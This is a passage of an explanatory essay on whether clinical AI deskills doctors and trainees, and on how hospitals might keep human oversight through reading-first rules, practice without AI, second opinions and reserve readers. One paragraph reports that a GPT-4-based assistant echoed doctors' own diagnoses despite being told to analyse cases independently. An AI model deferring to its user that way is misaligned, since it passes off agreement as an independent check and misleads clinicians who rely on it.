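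The study cannot show whether the doctors at the 42 facilities lost any skill, because nobody recorded whether the software was on during each colonoscopy. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, about three-quarters of the 124 doctors who answered a survey used the software in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies. If the software was off in 15% of colonoscopies and detection in those fell by six points, the overall rate would fall by only 0.9 points, and a larger gain with AI would hide that drop.

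A quarter of the doctors in the survey worried about relying on the software too much. Dominitz compared the problem to reversing cameras in cars, which may make drivers worse at parking without them but may also prevent accidents. If the software is always available, losing some unaided skill might be an acceptable trade-off. But the comparison leaves out the polyps that the software misses, which a doctor has to find unaided even when it is on.

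The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the software for all its facilities. The decision is understandable given the results, but it removes the comparison group that a study of deskilling would need.

### A trial that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in a random order. A trial that could tell the three explanations apart would first measure every doctor's performance without AI. Half the doctors, chosen at random, would then use AI for most of their patients for a year, while the other half worked without it. All the doctors would have regular days without AI, and patients would be assigned to days and doctors at random. Measurements would continue for several months after the software was removed, and then the two groups would swap.

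If the patients changed during the trial, detection would change in both groups. If the doctors had become less vigilant, the AI group would do worse on its days without AI but recover quickly once it stopped using the software entirely. If they had lost skill, they would recover slowly and also do worse on a test with recorded videos, even though they knew the videos contained polyps and had good reason to look carefully. Recording withdrawal times and eye movements would help confirm which explanation was right.

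The comparison before the swap would be the most reliable part. Removing the software can't return a doctor who has used AI for a year to their original state, so the effects of the first year may carry over into the second.

Some of the trial's colonoscopies could be tandem examinations, in which a second doctor examines the same patient immediately after the first. The share of adenomas that the first doctor missed depends much less on how many adenomas the patient had, so changes in the mix of patients would distort the results less. Tandem examinations are more trouble for patients and doctors, so a trial would probably use them only for a sample.

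The trial would also need about 3,400 colonoscopies in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%, and more to allow for differences between doctors. The Polish study had 795 from before AI was introduced and 648 from after.

A much smaller trial has started in Larissa, Greece. According to its registration, reproduced on the website Syfrah (2026), the researchers will randomly assign ten trainees to learn colonoscopy with or without AI, then swap the groups. They will compare the adenomas each trainee finds with those found by a supervising expert, and they expect their main results in 2027. The trial is too small to settle the question, but it uses random assignment, which the Norwegian study lacked.

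### Recognising what a polyp is

Besides finding polyps, a doctor performing a colonoscopy has to steer the camera, clean the lining, judge what kind of polyp each one is and remove it safely. AI might weaken one of these skills while leaving the others unchanged, or even improving one of them.

*Upskilling of Optical Diagnosis Performance Over Time with Computer Assisted Diagnosis Use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 30 doctors in Montreal could identify types of polyp by sight. A different type of software suggested a diagnosis for some polyps, and a laboratory later examined the tissue. Over about four and a half years and 2,855 polyps, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 3.4% a month with AI and 1.1% a month without it, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

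Oleksiw and colleagues think this supports the idea that AI can help doctors improve. But the improvement was clearer in diagnoses made with AI, and doctors may simply have learned when to follow its suggestions. The evidence of learning would be stronger if the doctors who used AI most improved faster at unaided diagnosis. The results at least show no sign that unaided diagnosis got worse.

Judging polyps may also be easier to learn than finding them, with or without AI. A doctor who misjudges a polyp's type and removes it learns of the mistake from the laboratory report within days, but one who overlooks a polyp has no tissue to send and may never find out.

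## Training doctors who have always had AI

The experienced doctors in the colonoscopy studies had learned to find polyps before detection software existed. Doctors who start training now may use it from their first day. If they never learn to find polyps on their own, a comparison like the Polish one will not reveal it, because they will have no earlier results without AI. Even the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, whose results stayed flat, had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before joining.

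### The argument for never-skilling

In a 2026 perspective article in *Nature Medicine*, Ke and colleagues argue that AI could prevent skills from forming. Quinn (2026) explains this argument for dentistry teachers in *AI In Dental Education*. Ke and colleagues think AI does harm when it gives answers to learners who still need to build their own reasoning, but can help later by prompting them to reflect on a diagnosis and criticise it.

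*Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) reports three ways that Nan Liu, a member of the team, thinks AI could harm students' learning. Students may never learn to reason their way to an answer because the AI supplies it. They may not learn when to trust the AI and when to check it. They may also stop monitoring their own thinking, and so fail to notice when they are unsure. For example, a trainee who read 2,000 lung scans with the AI's circles already on them would get plenty of practice at judging circled spots but hardly any at deciding where to look.

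According to Quinn, the argument draws on four ideas from research on learning. "Desirable difficulties" are obstacles that slow practice but make what is learned last longer. Students who try to recall a passage, for instance, usually remember it better than students who reread it. Deliberate practice means working repeatedly on a weakness, with feedback on each attempt. Both ideas suggest that trainees need to attempt readings themselves.

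Cognitive load theory starts from the fact that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. Beginners therefore often learn more from studying a worked solution than from trying to solve the problem themselves. As learners improve, such guidance becomes less useful and can even hinder their learning, a finding known as the expertise-reversal effect.

These last two ideas fit the argument less well, because they seem to support giving beginners a lot of help and withdrawing it later. Ke and colleagues could reply that a worked solution shows the steps, whereas most diagnostic programs show only the answer. That is a good reply, but it implies that the problem is how the AI presents its output rather than the use of AI itself. A program that reliably took beginners through each step might work well early in training.

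Quinn describes the argument as theoretical and says its early evidence comes from outside clinical settings. Ke and colleagues have therefore inferred that never-skilling threatens doctors, without measuring it in trainees. Laurah Turner, who oversees AI in education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, told Cottingham that the research needed for a clean comparison "hasn't actually been done yet". The school uses AI exercises from the first year.

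*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students diagnosed less accurately with misleading AI explanations than with no explanation. The students' confidence also stopped matching how often they were right. The paper cites this as mis-skilling, but the result could equally be automation bias. To show mis-skilling, researchers would have to find that the students kept making the same errors after the AI was removed.

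### Residents who read X-rays with AI

*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni et al., 2025), a small Italian study, seems at first to suggest the opposite. Eight radiology residents in Brescia, four in their first year and four in their third, scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. The score gives each of six lung zones 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 18. Each resident scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button, and 50 with the AI's scores on the screen from the start. Five radiologists had already agreed on a reference score for every image.

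When the residents had a choice, they asked for the AI in 70% of cases. They made smaller errors with the AI than without it, whether they had to request it or it was always on. Agreement among them, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.665 without the AI to 0.788 when they could request it and 0.813 when it was always on. Agreement is weak evidence of learning, because eight residents who copied the AI would agree perfectly. The smaller errors show that the AI helped, but copying it would also have reduced errors, since it had outperformed the average radiologist in earlier tests.

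Savardi and colleagues also looked at what happened when the AI was wrong. Expert radiologists had decided that an error of up to 2 points in the total was acceptable. When the AI was wrong by slightly more than that, the residents' errors grew roughly in step with the AI's. When it was wrong by more than 3 points, the residents followed it less closely, which Savardi and colleagues call resilience. But the residents' average error on those X-rays was still larger than the radiologists considered acceptable, at 2.88 points with the button and 2.75 with the AI always on.

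The study did not test the residents without AI afterwards, so it cannot show whether their unaided skill improved or declined. Having them read another 50 X-rays without AI a few weeks later would have helped, especially with a comparison group who had practised without it.

### AI as a teacher

Trials that use AI for teaching come closer to answering the question. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* (2025) describes one in which medical students got better at identifying hip fractures after training with AI. Those with low initial scores improved most. A similar trial with chest X-rays found no significant benefit, but its students practised on only 15 cases, compared with 100 in the hip trial, and had to look for several kinds of finding.

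Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, review trials with residents. In one, 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images by studying alone, with diagnostic software or with an expert. Their average scores afterwards were 38, 52 and 54 out of 100, respectively. In an 18-month trial of thyroid ultrasound, residents who trained with AI also became more accurate than those who trained conventionally. *AI-driven intelligent training enhances clinical competence in oncology residency* (2026) reports that residents in an AI-based programme classified 88.9% of breast ultrasound images correctly, compared with 75.4% in the control group. The AI-trained residents still scored higher on a test of retained skills three months later. Results like these count against never-skilling only if the residents took the tests without AI, which Li and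 colleagues do not specify in their summary.

An AI program may rate the same thyroid nodule differently depending on the angle of the ultrasound image. In a trial with 52 residents, Fu, Cui and colleagues (2026, *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource*) used this inconsistency in teaching to get residents to compare the views and reason about the nodule. Such teaching gives residents practice in doubting the program as well as in reading the image.

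*Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* (2026) combined 12 randomised trials of simulation training. AI-assisted training was better than traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures, but not significantly different for assessment and diagnosis. It therefore seems to be a reasonable way to teach diagnosis.

Most of these trials tested AI as a planned teaching tool, whereas a busy hospital uses it to get through the day's images. A resident could benefit from an AI course and still spend most of the week confirming the software's answers.

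### Reading first

Recording a reading before seeing the AI's is one way for trainees to keep learning from daily work. Some trainees already do something similar. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), German trainees in general practice commonly worked out their own hypotheses and then used AI to challenge them. The Brescia residents also preferred to see the AI's score after forming their own.

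Under a reading-first rule, the trainee writes down a reading, the software locks it before showing the AI's, and a supervisor settles any disagreement. The written record matters because people who have seen an answer easily believe they would have found it themselves.

Suppose a 70-year-old man has a chest X-ray because of a cough and a recent fall. The trainee and the AI read it separately, and the supervisor reads it before looking at either result.

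| What is on the X-ray | Trainee's reading | AI's reading | Supervisor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line near the edge of the right lung | Fold of skin | Collapsed lung | Fold of skin |
| A small spot behind the left collarbone | Not reported | Nodule | Possible nodule, needs a CT scan |
| A hazy patch low in the left lung | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| A cracked rib | Not reported | Not reported | Cracked rib |

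The supervisor points out that blood vessels continue beyond the line on the right, which they wouldn't if the lung had shrunk away from the chest wall. The trainee was right, and now has a better reason for the decision and knows about one of the program's mistakes. The trainee overlooked the spot behind the collarbone, where bone hides part of the lung, so the supervisor suggests checking that area on every X-ray. If the trainee had seen the AI's reading first, the spot might have seemed obvious, and the trainee might have accepted the mistaken finding of a collapsed lung.

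The supervisor has to read the whole image because the trainee and the AI can miss the same thing. Neither reported the cracked rib, so there was no disagreement to draw attention to it.

If a trainee reads 40 X-rays a day and disagrees with the AI on ten, discussing each disagreement with a supervisor for three minutes adds half an hour to the supervisor's day. The discussion is probably still worth keeping. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* (2026), first-year residents scored highest when they used AI and then discussed the material with a teacher, although every group studied for the same total time.

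The risk to patients is small if the AI's reading appears soon afterwards and the supervisor checks the final report. Emergencies are an exception. If the AI detects possible bleeding in the brain, it should alert staff immediately, even if a trainee loses the chance to find it.

### Does the order affect accuracy?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared giving doctors AI advice before they made their own assessment with giving it afterwards. They randomly assigned 70 American doctors, 39 of them residents, to one of the two. The doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. They listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and the next steps.

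Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who gave their own answers first averaged 75% using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. They also took about a minute less per case, although that difference could be due to chance.

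This is some evidence that reading first could make today's decisions slightly worse. Everett and colleagues did not test what the doctors had learned, so we don't know which group would have become better doctors. The written cases also gave the doctors the patient's history, examination findings and test results, so they did not have to notice a faint shadow or decide what to ask. In Pesapane's experiment with mammograms, which is closer to image reading, the order made little difference to how often radiologists followed the AI's errors. The case for having trainees read first therefore rests on the practice it gives them rather than on preventing a particular mistake.

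In the trial, the AI also tended to follow the doctor, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently first, according to the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the doctor's answers, but in only 3% when it had not. A hospital that uses a language model should hide the trainee's reading from the model until the model has given its own. Otherwise, the trainee may mistake a repetition of their own reading for an independent opinion. Programs that receive only the image do not have this problem.

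### When to introduce AI

Ke and colleagues propose three phases of training. In the first, learners build basic knowledge and reasoning without AI doing the reasoning for them, and must show they can manage alone. In the second, they work with AI in exercises where they look for its errors and correct them. In the third, they use it on patients under supervision and learn when to rely on it.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has taken a similar but more cautious position. Its *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025) makes six recommendations. Before using AI, doctors should have basic skill in ordinary endoscopy and understand how AI works. Training programmes should include practice with approved systems and teach doctors not to rely on AI alone. They should also cover automation bias and its opposite,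 algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to disregard a program's output after seeing it make a mistake. Clinics should track measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI.

Between 90% and 99% of the experts who voted agreed with each recommendation, but they had little evidence. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that no study directly supports the requirement for basic skill. They make no recommendation about whether trainees should start with AI or learn the basics first, which is a little odd because a beginner does not yet have the basic skill that the first recommendation requires.

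Tracking detection rates would also be of limited use for individual trainees. If a trainee finds adenomas in 30% of 200 colonoscopies, chance alone could easily move that rate by six percentage points in either direction, as much as the fall reported in Poland. A trainee who has always used AI also has no earlier rate without it for comparison. Mori and colleagues suggest that a period without AI might be needed to see its effect on doctors' abilities, and such a period would provide that comparison.

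Tsim and colleagues object to moving a whole year group through fixed phases, because a person may be ready to use AI for one task and not another. A resident might read wrist fractures well but still be a beginner with bone tumours. Tsim and colleagues would rather have learners judge, task by task, how much help is appropriate. But beginners are poor judges of their own ability. In one study the paper cites, at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. A short unaided test for each kind of task would be a safer guide, though someone would have to write and mark the tests.

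Delaying AI has a drawback for patients, because beginners often gain most from its help, as medical students did when they read ECGs with the computer's report. Supervisors would have to find the mistakes that the AI would have prevented. A ban may also be hard to enforce, because a hospital can switch off the software on its own computers but not on a trainee's phone. Tsim and colleagues cite a survey in which 85.5% of trainee doctors already used AI for purposes such as clinical decisions, writing and research.

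### Sessions without AI

Trainees who have passed an unaided test can still lose the skill later. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, want hospitals to schedule practice sessions without digital aids. They accept some risk and lower efficiency during these sessions because they regard difficulty as part of learning.

The risk to patients when trainees work without AI depends on the task. With X-rays, the AI can check each image after the trainee has finished and before the report goes out, so the patient loses little except time. Practicing on old images with known outcomes poses no risk to patients.

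Colonoscopy is different because nobody can point out a missed polyp once the camera is out. In the randomised trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by eight percentage points. On that basis, a trainee who did 50 colonoscopies a year without AI would find adenomas in about four fewer patients. A supervisor watching the live video could catch some of the missed adenomas, especially with a second screen that showed only the supervisor the software's boxes. That would need suitable equipment and an expert's full attention.

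### The comparison with pilots

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an earlier form of this problem, mainly in industrial plants, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. Operators then spend most of their time watching a process that runs well, so they get little practice for the hardest part of the job, which is taking over when something unusual goes wrong. Bainbridge also noted that the operators of early automated plants had often run such plants by hand, but that later generations would not have this experience.

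*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) describes how pilots came to depend on automation. A senior pilot called some younger colleagues "children of the magenta line", after the coloured route on their displays, because they depended on the autopilot and lacked the confidence to fly by hand. In 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic system to control the plane's speed as they approached San Francisco. They had set it up wrongly and did not realise that the plane was becoming too slow to stay in the air, and it crashed.

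Airlines now encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good or the workload is low. Pilots also have to practise in simulators, for 48 hours every three years under European Union rules. Ong and colleagues propose similar measures for doctors, including a minimum amount of unaided work, simulated AI failures and occasional unannounced breaks from AI. The European simulator requirement comes to about two working days a year, so a department with 30 radiologists that adopted it would lose about 60 days of reading a year, and its patients might wait longer for results.

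The comparison with aviation supports regular practice, but it is weaker as a guide to catching errors. Ong and colleagues point out that aviation systems have known limits and standard warnings. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system, for example, above its maximum crosswind. A diagnostic program can give a wrong answer that looks just like a right one, so the doctor may have no clear signal to take over. The Asiana crew also missed a silent failure, but their instruments showed the falling speed, while nothing on a radiologist's screen shows that the last patient's cancer went unreported.

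Patients also vary more than aircraft. A pilot can rehearse an engine failure in a simulator that behaves much like the real plane, but no set of practice cases covers every way a disease can appear.

In another respect, doctors who read images have an advantage over pilots because they are easier to test realistically. Testing a pilot takes an expensive simulator, but an old mammogram looks the same as a new one and appears on the same screen. A hospital could give its radiologists 50 old cases, include some wrong AI readings, and compare their answers with what later happened to the patients. Medicine has been slow to require such tests. Ong and colleagues cite Britain's diabetic eye screening programme, which regularly tests its graders, as one of the few examples.

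Someone still has to choose those cases, settle disagreements between trainees and the AI, and decide who is ready to work with it. Most of the people who can do this today learned to read images before AI arrived, like the operators Bainbridge described, who had run their plants by hand. Hospitals will need to replace them. If training every clinician to the same standard costs too much, hospitals will have to decide which ones to train to it.

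## Dividing clinical expertise to keep oversight

If training every clinician to read images unaided costs too much, a hospital could divide the skills among its staff. Some clinicians would keep reading images without AI. Others would specialise in a particular program and learn where it tends to fail. When a doctor and a program disagreed, a colleague could give a second opinion. The hospital as a whole could then still check its programs, even though no single person would have all the skills required.

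Nobody seems to have proposed all of this as one plan. *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) sets out a rule for second opinions. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes nurses at Duke University's hospital who came to specialise in working with a sepsis warning system. There is no comparable source for a reserve of radiologists who read without AI, but the numbers in mammogram reading suggest one, because when AI leaves fewer readings to share out, a service can keep only some of its radiologists in full practice.

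A better-known proposal, from Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, divides the work between AI and radiologists rather than among clinicians. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes three versions. In the first, AI prepares the case, for example by collecting the patient's history, before a radiologist reads the images. In the second, the radiologist reads first and AI drafts the report. In the third, AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they work together on the rest. Rajpurkar's reason, quoted in Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology*, is that "radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves".

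A chest X-ray program called ChestLink already works somewhat like the last version. According to *Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and Avnoon, 2025), it received European certification in 2022 to report on X-rays without a radiologist, but only for healthy patients. Although this settles who reads each X-ray, noticing that the program had cleared a patient with a tumour would still take somebody who can read chest X-rays.

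### Nurses who interpret a model's alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. At Duke, about one in five patients admitted to the hospital developed it, and about one in ten of those patients died there. An earlier warning system showed doctors and nurses pop-ups in the electronic records. It fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications.

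For the new system, Sepsis Watch, the hospital sent the alerts to a small group of rapid response nurses instead. Every hour, a neural network estimated each emergency patient's risk from vital signs, laboratory results and medical history. Patients with a risk above 60% appeared in red on the nurse's iPad. The software also checked every five minutes whether anyone already met the criteria for sepsis, and showed those patients in black. The nurses could not diagnose sepsis themselves. They phoned the emergency physician about every patient in either colour, and the physician decided whether to treat for sepsis. If so, the nurse used the iPad to make sure the treatment was completed.

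Only about one in five of the red alerts was correct, so a nurse who simply read out the scores might soon have become as unwelcome as the pop-ups. The nurses began opening each patient's record before they phoned, which the designers had not planned. This let them describe the patient's condition and answer the physician's questions. A nurse might find, for instance, that a patient with a high white cell count was taking steroids, which can raise the count without infection.

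Sendak and colleagues report that the nurses became experts at evaluating sepsis remotely. Nurses usually assess patients in person, but these nurses learned to use laboratory results, vital signs and notes to assess patients they had never seen. They also learned how much weight to give the score. Staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot, but they adjusted as they gained experience with it.

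The emergency physicians did not see the app. Unlike the nurses, they had the chance to examine the patient and the authority to make a diagnosis. They also had a separate way to learn about sepsis, through a committee that met monthly to discuss individual cases in which diagnosis or treatment had failed.

In a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based partly on drug labels, the hospital warned clinicians that the model had not been trained or tested on patients in intensive care and had learned to recognise only the first episode of sepsis in a hospital stay. A nurse could learn both facts in a minute, but judging from a record whether a high score made sense took practice, as the limits of documentation in image reading would suggest.

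Sepsis Watch is a good example of divided expertise but weak evidence that it works. Sendak and colleagues, who built the system themselves, based their account on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. They do not report whether patients did better or how many wrong alerts the nurses and physicians recognised, and they leave open how the system will affect professional skill and training.

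The arrangement also deals mainly with false alarms. Nobody phones about a patient with a low score, so emergency staff have to find the patients the model misses through ordinary vigilance, which might weaken once they expect a call. A call from a respected nurse who has read the record is also harder to dismiss than a pop-up. This helps when the model is right, but the call could also pass on the model's mistakes.

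### Specialists in a tool

Image-reading programs create similar roles. Raz and colleagues describe companies choosing "champions" from a hospital's staff, and physicians testing the AI's quality by working out where it is good enough and where it raises too many alarms. These roles exist partly because companies usually stop their systems from learning once a hospital has installed them, to avoid needing new FDA approval. The staff therefore have to adjust to a program that cannot adapt to their hospital.

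A champion chosen by the company may be an enthusiast, so a hospital that wants honest reports of failures would do better to choose its own. Duke was more careful. The first four people to use Sepsis Watch were clinical experts who had helped design it. They worked with it during a three-month silent period, so they could learn how it behaved before it launched and affected anyone's care. They later helped train others.

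A specialist in a tool still needs to know a lot about the disease. The skin clinicians whom Partridge and colleagues interviewed thought that deciding whether to use an AI's output depended on expertise they already had. One general practitioner called AI "a useful tool for an intelligent doctor who knows its limitations". The nurses at Duke also had expertise, since they belonged to a specialised team that responded to patients who were getting worse. A hospital could probably let its tool specialists do fewer unaided readings than their colleagues, but they would still need to do some.

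### A second doctor when the program disagrees

Kempt and Nagel, two ethicists at RWTH Aachen University, start from what happens when two doctors disagree. The doctors count as equals, so neither can ignore the other. They exchange reasons, and one may persuade the other, or both may decide they need another test. A doctor can't settle a disagreement with a program this way, because the program does not respond to reasons. The doctor also can't dismiss its result without justification, and remains responsible for what happens to the patient.

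One proposal is a "rule of disagreement". The physician makes a diagnosis, and the program then gives its own. The physician can proceed if the two match, but another physician must give an opinion if they conflict. A person who can be held responsible has then considered every contested diagnosis, and the hospital uses a second doctor's time only when the physician and the program disagree.

To explain why a good track record is not enough, Kempt and Nagel imagine a doctor who consults a reliable colleague. The colleague gives a different diagnosis, then dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. They think the doctor should not just adopt the colleague's diagnosis. That seems right, but the doctor would have a strong reason to look again, and perhaps to order another test. A doctor should respond the same way when a program that is usually right gives a different diagnosis, even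 if no other physician is available.

Kempt and Nagel expect the rule to prevent deskilling, because doctors must still make the initial diagnosis and settle conflicts. This holds only if doctors reach the initial diagnosis on their own. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, acknowledge that a physician might run the program first and then work backwards to a diagnosis that fits. They suggest software that responds only after the physician has committed to an answer, much like the reading-first rule for trainees.

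The rule requires every physician to be able to make a first diagnosis, so it does not by itself divide expertise. It would if the second opinions came from a small group of especially practised readers.

Getting a second opinion every time a radiologist and the tool differ could also be expensive. At Urbanside, they differed in most cases, so a breast radiologist there who saw 100 patients a day would need more than 50 second opinions a day. A hospital would have to decide which differences matter. The difference between a bone age of "between 8 and 9" and one of nearly 10 might not matter, but the difference between a suspected cancer and a normal reading certainly would.

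Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, raise further objections with an imaginary case. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut, which makes blood thinners risky. A program recommends a full dose, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Finding a second doctor takes time the patient may not have, and that doctor might recommend yet another treatment. Pozzi and colleagues would rather the doctor treat the disagreement as a reason to reconsider. The doctor might then settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither the doctor nor the program had first suggested.

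The objection about time is serious, but the rest of the example is about treatment, and Kempt and Nagel wrote their rule for diagnosis. A second reader may well find the right answer to whether there is a clot in the lung, but a third opinion may not help decide whether to treat a small one, because that depends partly on how the patient feels about the risk of bleeding.

The rule also does not catch cases where the physician and the program make the same mistake. Pozzi and colleagues object to the assumption that agreement is unproblematic. Jongsma and Sand argued for a symmetrical burden of proof between people and AI in *Agree to disagree*, an earlier reply to Kempt and Nagel. A hospital could catch some shared mistakes by also sending a random sample of agreed diagnoses for a second opinion.

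### A reserve of unaided readers

Many radiologists still do much of their work without AI. Hundreds of imaging algorithms have FDA approval, but according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, they cover only a small fraction of the tasks radiologists do. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer. A radiologist who reads thyroid or spine scans may therefore work without AI because few products exist for them. Mammography has more products, so a hospital would have to deliberately keep some radiologists reading mammograms without AI.

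In a service that screens 50,000 women a year, two reserve readers would need a fifth of all the mammograms for each to meet the English minimum of 5,000 readings. At the usual rate of about five cancers per 1,000 women, each would see around 25 cancers a year. The women would not miss out on AI, because the program could read their mammograms after the reserve reader had recorded an opinion. In effect, these readers would take on most of the sessions without AI that the service might otherwise spread across all its readers.

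The choice of cases matters as much as the number. If a service sent its reserve readers only the disputed mammograms, where their skill seems most useful, they would see few ordinary healthy breasts and could lose their sense of how much these vary. They would also never see the cancers that both the program and their colleagues had missed. A random sample avoids both problems but contains few rare diseases. Someone who reads 5,000 cases a year would see a condition that affects one patient in 10,000 about once every two years, so the service would have to add old cases with known outcomes.

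A reserve would help track a program's error rate. If its members read 500 random cases a month and the program is wrong in 5% of cases, they should find about 25 errors, though chance alone could easily make that 16 or 34. A jump to 50 errors would be obvious within a month, but a rise in the rate from 5% to 6% would take much longer to detect. The count would also depend on the readers' accuracy, since they would sometimes mistake a correct reading by the program for an error.

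A small group of radiologists who can read without AI would be much less useful as a backup. If 20 radiologists each usually read 100 cases a day with AI, and only two of them could still read well without it, the hospital could safely read only about 200 of its 2,000 daily cases during a software failure.

Reserve readers would also lack the feel for a program that comes from using it. The radiologists who had worked with one mammography tool for a year knew that it gave high scores to breasts with surgical scars. A reserve reader might have to work out the reason for each of those scores, or might give them too much weight. Pairing reserve readers with tool specialists would help. Rotating people between the two roles every six months or so would also help, although those returning to unaided reading might keep habits they had picked up from the AI.

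*Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) proposes nearly the opposite approach, in which each physician and the AI form a single unit responsible for the diagnosis. The physician always sees the original evidence alongside the AI's analysis, and the software requires the physician to justify agreeing or disagreeing with it. Physicians don't have to hand cases to colleagues, so nothing gets lost between them. But every physician has to keep the skill to judge the evidence, a requirement that divided expertise is meant to avoid.

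### When the disease groups change

A reserve would preserve the skill of recognising diseases as doctors define them now. In *Ontological deskilling*, the immunologist Anastasios Germenis argues that this may not be enough, because the definitions are changing. Doctors learn categories such as "asthma" or "breast cancer", which influence what they notice before they start to reason deliberately. Precision medicine, which bases treatment on biological and statistical differences between patients, often groups people differently. A molecular marker may put two patients with the same diagnosis in different groups, and a predicted illness may put someone who feels well in a high-risk group. In what Germenis calls "ontological deskilling", doctors keep their skill, but it no longer fits what they have to judge.

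For example, two lung tumours might look the same on a scan, while an algorithm assigns one patient to a group that tends to respond to a drug and the other to a group that does not. A reserve reader could confirm that both patients have tumours but could not check the grouping, however many scans they had read unaided. The grouping would have to be checked against how patients in each group respond to the drug, just as a weak heart that only a neural network can detect on an ECG would have to be confirmed by other means.

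Germenis therefore thinks that testing how clinicians perform without AI covers only part of the problem. In Germenis's view, clinicians should also be able to explain how patients with the same diagnosis can need different treatment when doctors group them by mechanism, risk or likely response. The argument is conceptual, and it applies much less to tools that detect polyps, broken ribs or bleeding vessels in the retina, because the doctor and the program are identifying the same thing.

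The British team developing algorithms for pulmonary hypertension has already encountered such a case. In *Professional expectations and patient expectations concerning the development of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Winter and Carusi (2022) held a workshop with ten people, mostly clinicians and scientists, and a separate discussion with patients and their carers. One clinician described a measurement from an imaging algorithm that matched patients' later outcomes but did not fit the clinician's understanding of the disease. Either the measurement reflected something new about pulmonary hypertension, or it was a proxy for something else, in which case the clinician wondered whether to trust the algorithm's mathematics.

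Deciding between these takes knowledge of the disease and of the algorithm, and a sense of when one should revise the other. This is difficult when expertise is divided. A reserve reader might think the measurement was nonsense, while a tool specialist might accept it because it predicted outcomes well. The clinician could ask the right question because they had experience with both the patients and the algorithm's development. Two specialists could perhaps arrive at that question together, but they would have to talk regularly and understand much of each other's work.

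Expertise in rare diseases is also already divided between general hospitals and specialist centres, and the people at both meetings wanted to keep it that way. One carer's daughter had spent a year in and out of a general hospital, where doctors suspected a heart valve problem, before a specialist centre investigated her for pulmonary hypertension. The participants wanted an algorithm to get patients to specialists sooner, not to help general hospitals make the diagnosis themselves. They also wanted the specialists to be responsible for the result.

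They were less sure that such specialists would always exist. A radiologist expected the imaging algorithm to outperform junior colleagues, and worried about over-reliance in the next generation rather than the current one. A patient asked how clinicians would learn and grow if they could not question the AI. Another clinician saw no need to know exactly how an algorithm worked if they had tested it and seen it perform well. All of them were discussing systems still in development, so their comments are expectations rather than observations.

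### When checking makes diagnoses worse

All these arrangements assume that human checking is worth keeping, which is doubtful if the AI is much more accurate than the people who check it. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in which the system and physicians each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. The gap was smaller for more typical emergency cases (80% versus 47%).

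Physicians who always replaced such a system's diagnosis with their own would harm many patients. But the study compared physicians with the AI rather than having them check its readings. A physician who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve its results by checking them, as long as the physician corrects more wrong readings than they overturn correct ones.

If an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, a doctor who catches 30% of them corrects 15. If the same doctor also overturns 2% of the 950 correct readings, 19 correct readings become wrong. The AI alone would have been right 950 times, but the AI and doctor together are right 946 times. Accepting 98% of the correct readings is not enough in this case, because the doctor would need to accept at least 98.4% to avoid making the results worse.

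The condition is *c* × *e* > *o* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the doctor corrects, and *o* is the share of correct readings the doctor overturns. The table shows the same doctor working with three different AIs.

| AI errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Correct readings spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 18 | 12 more correct |
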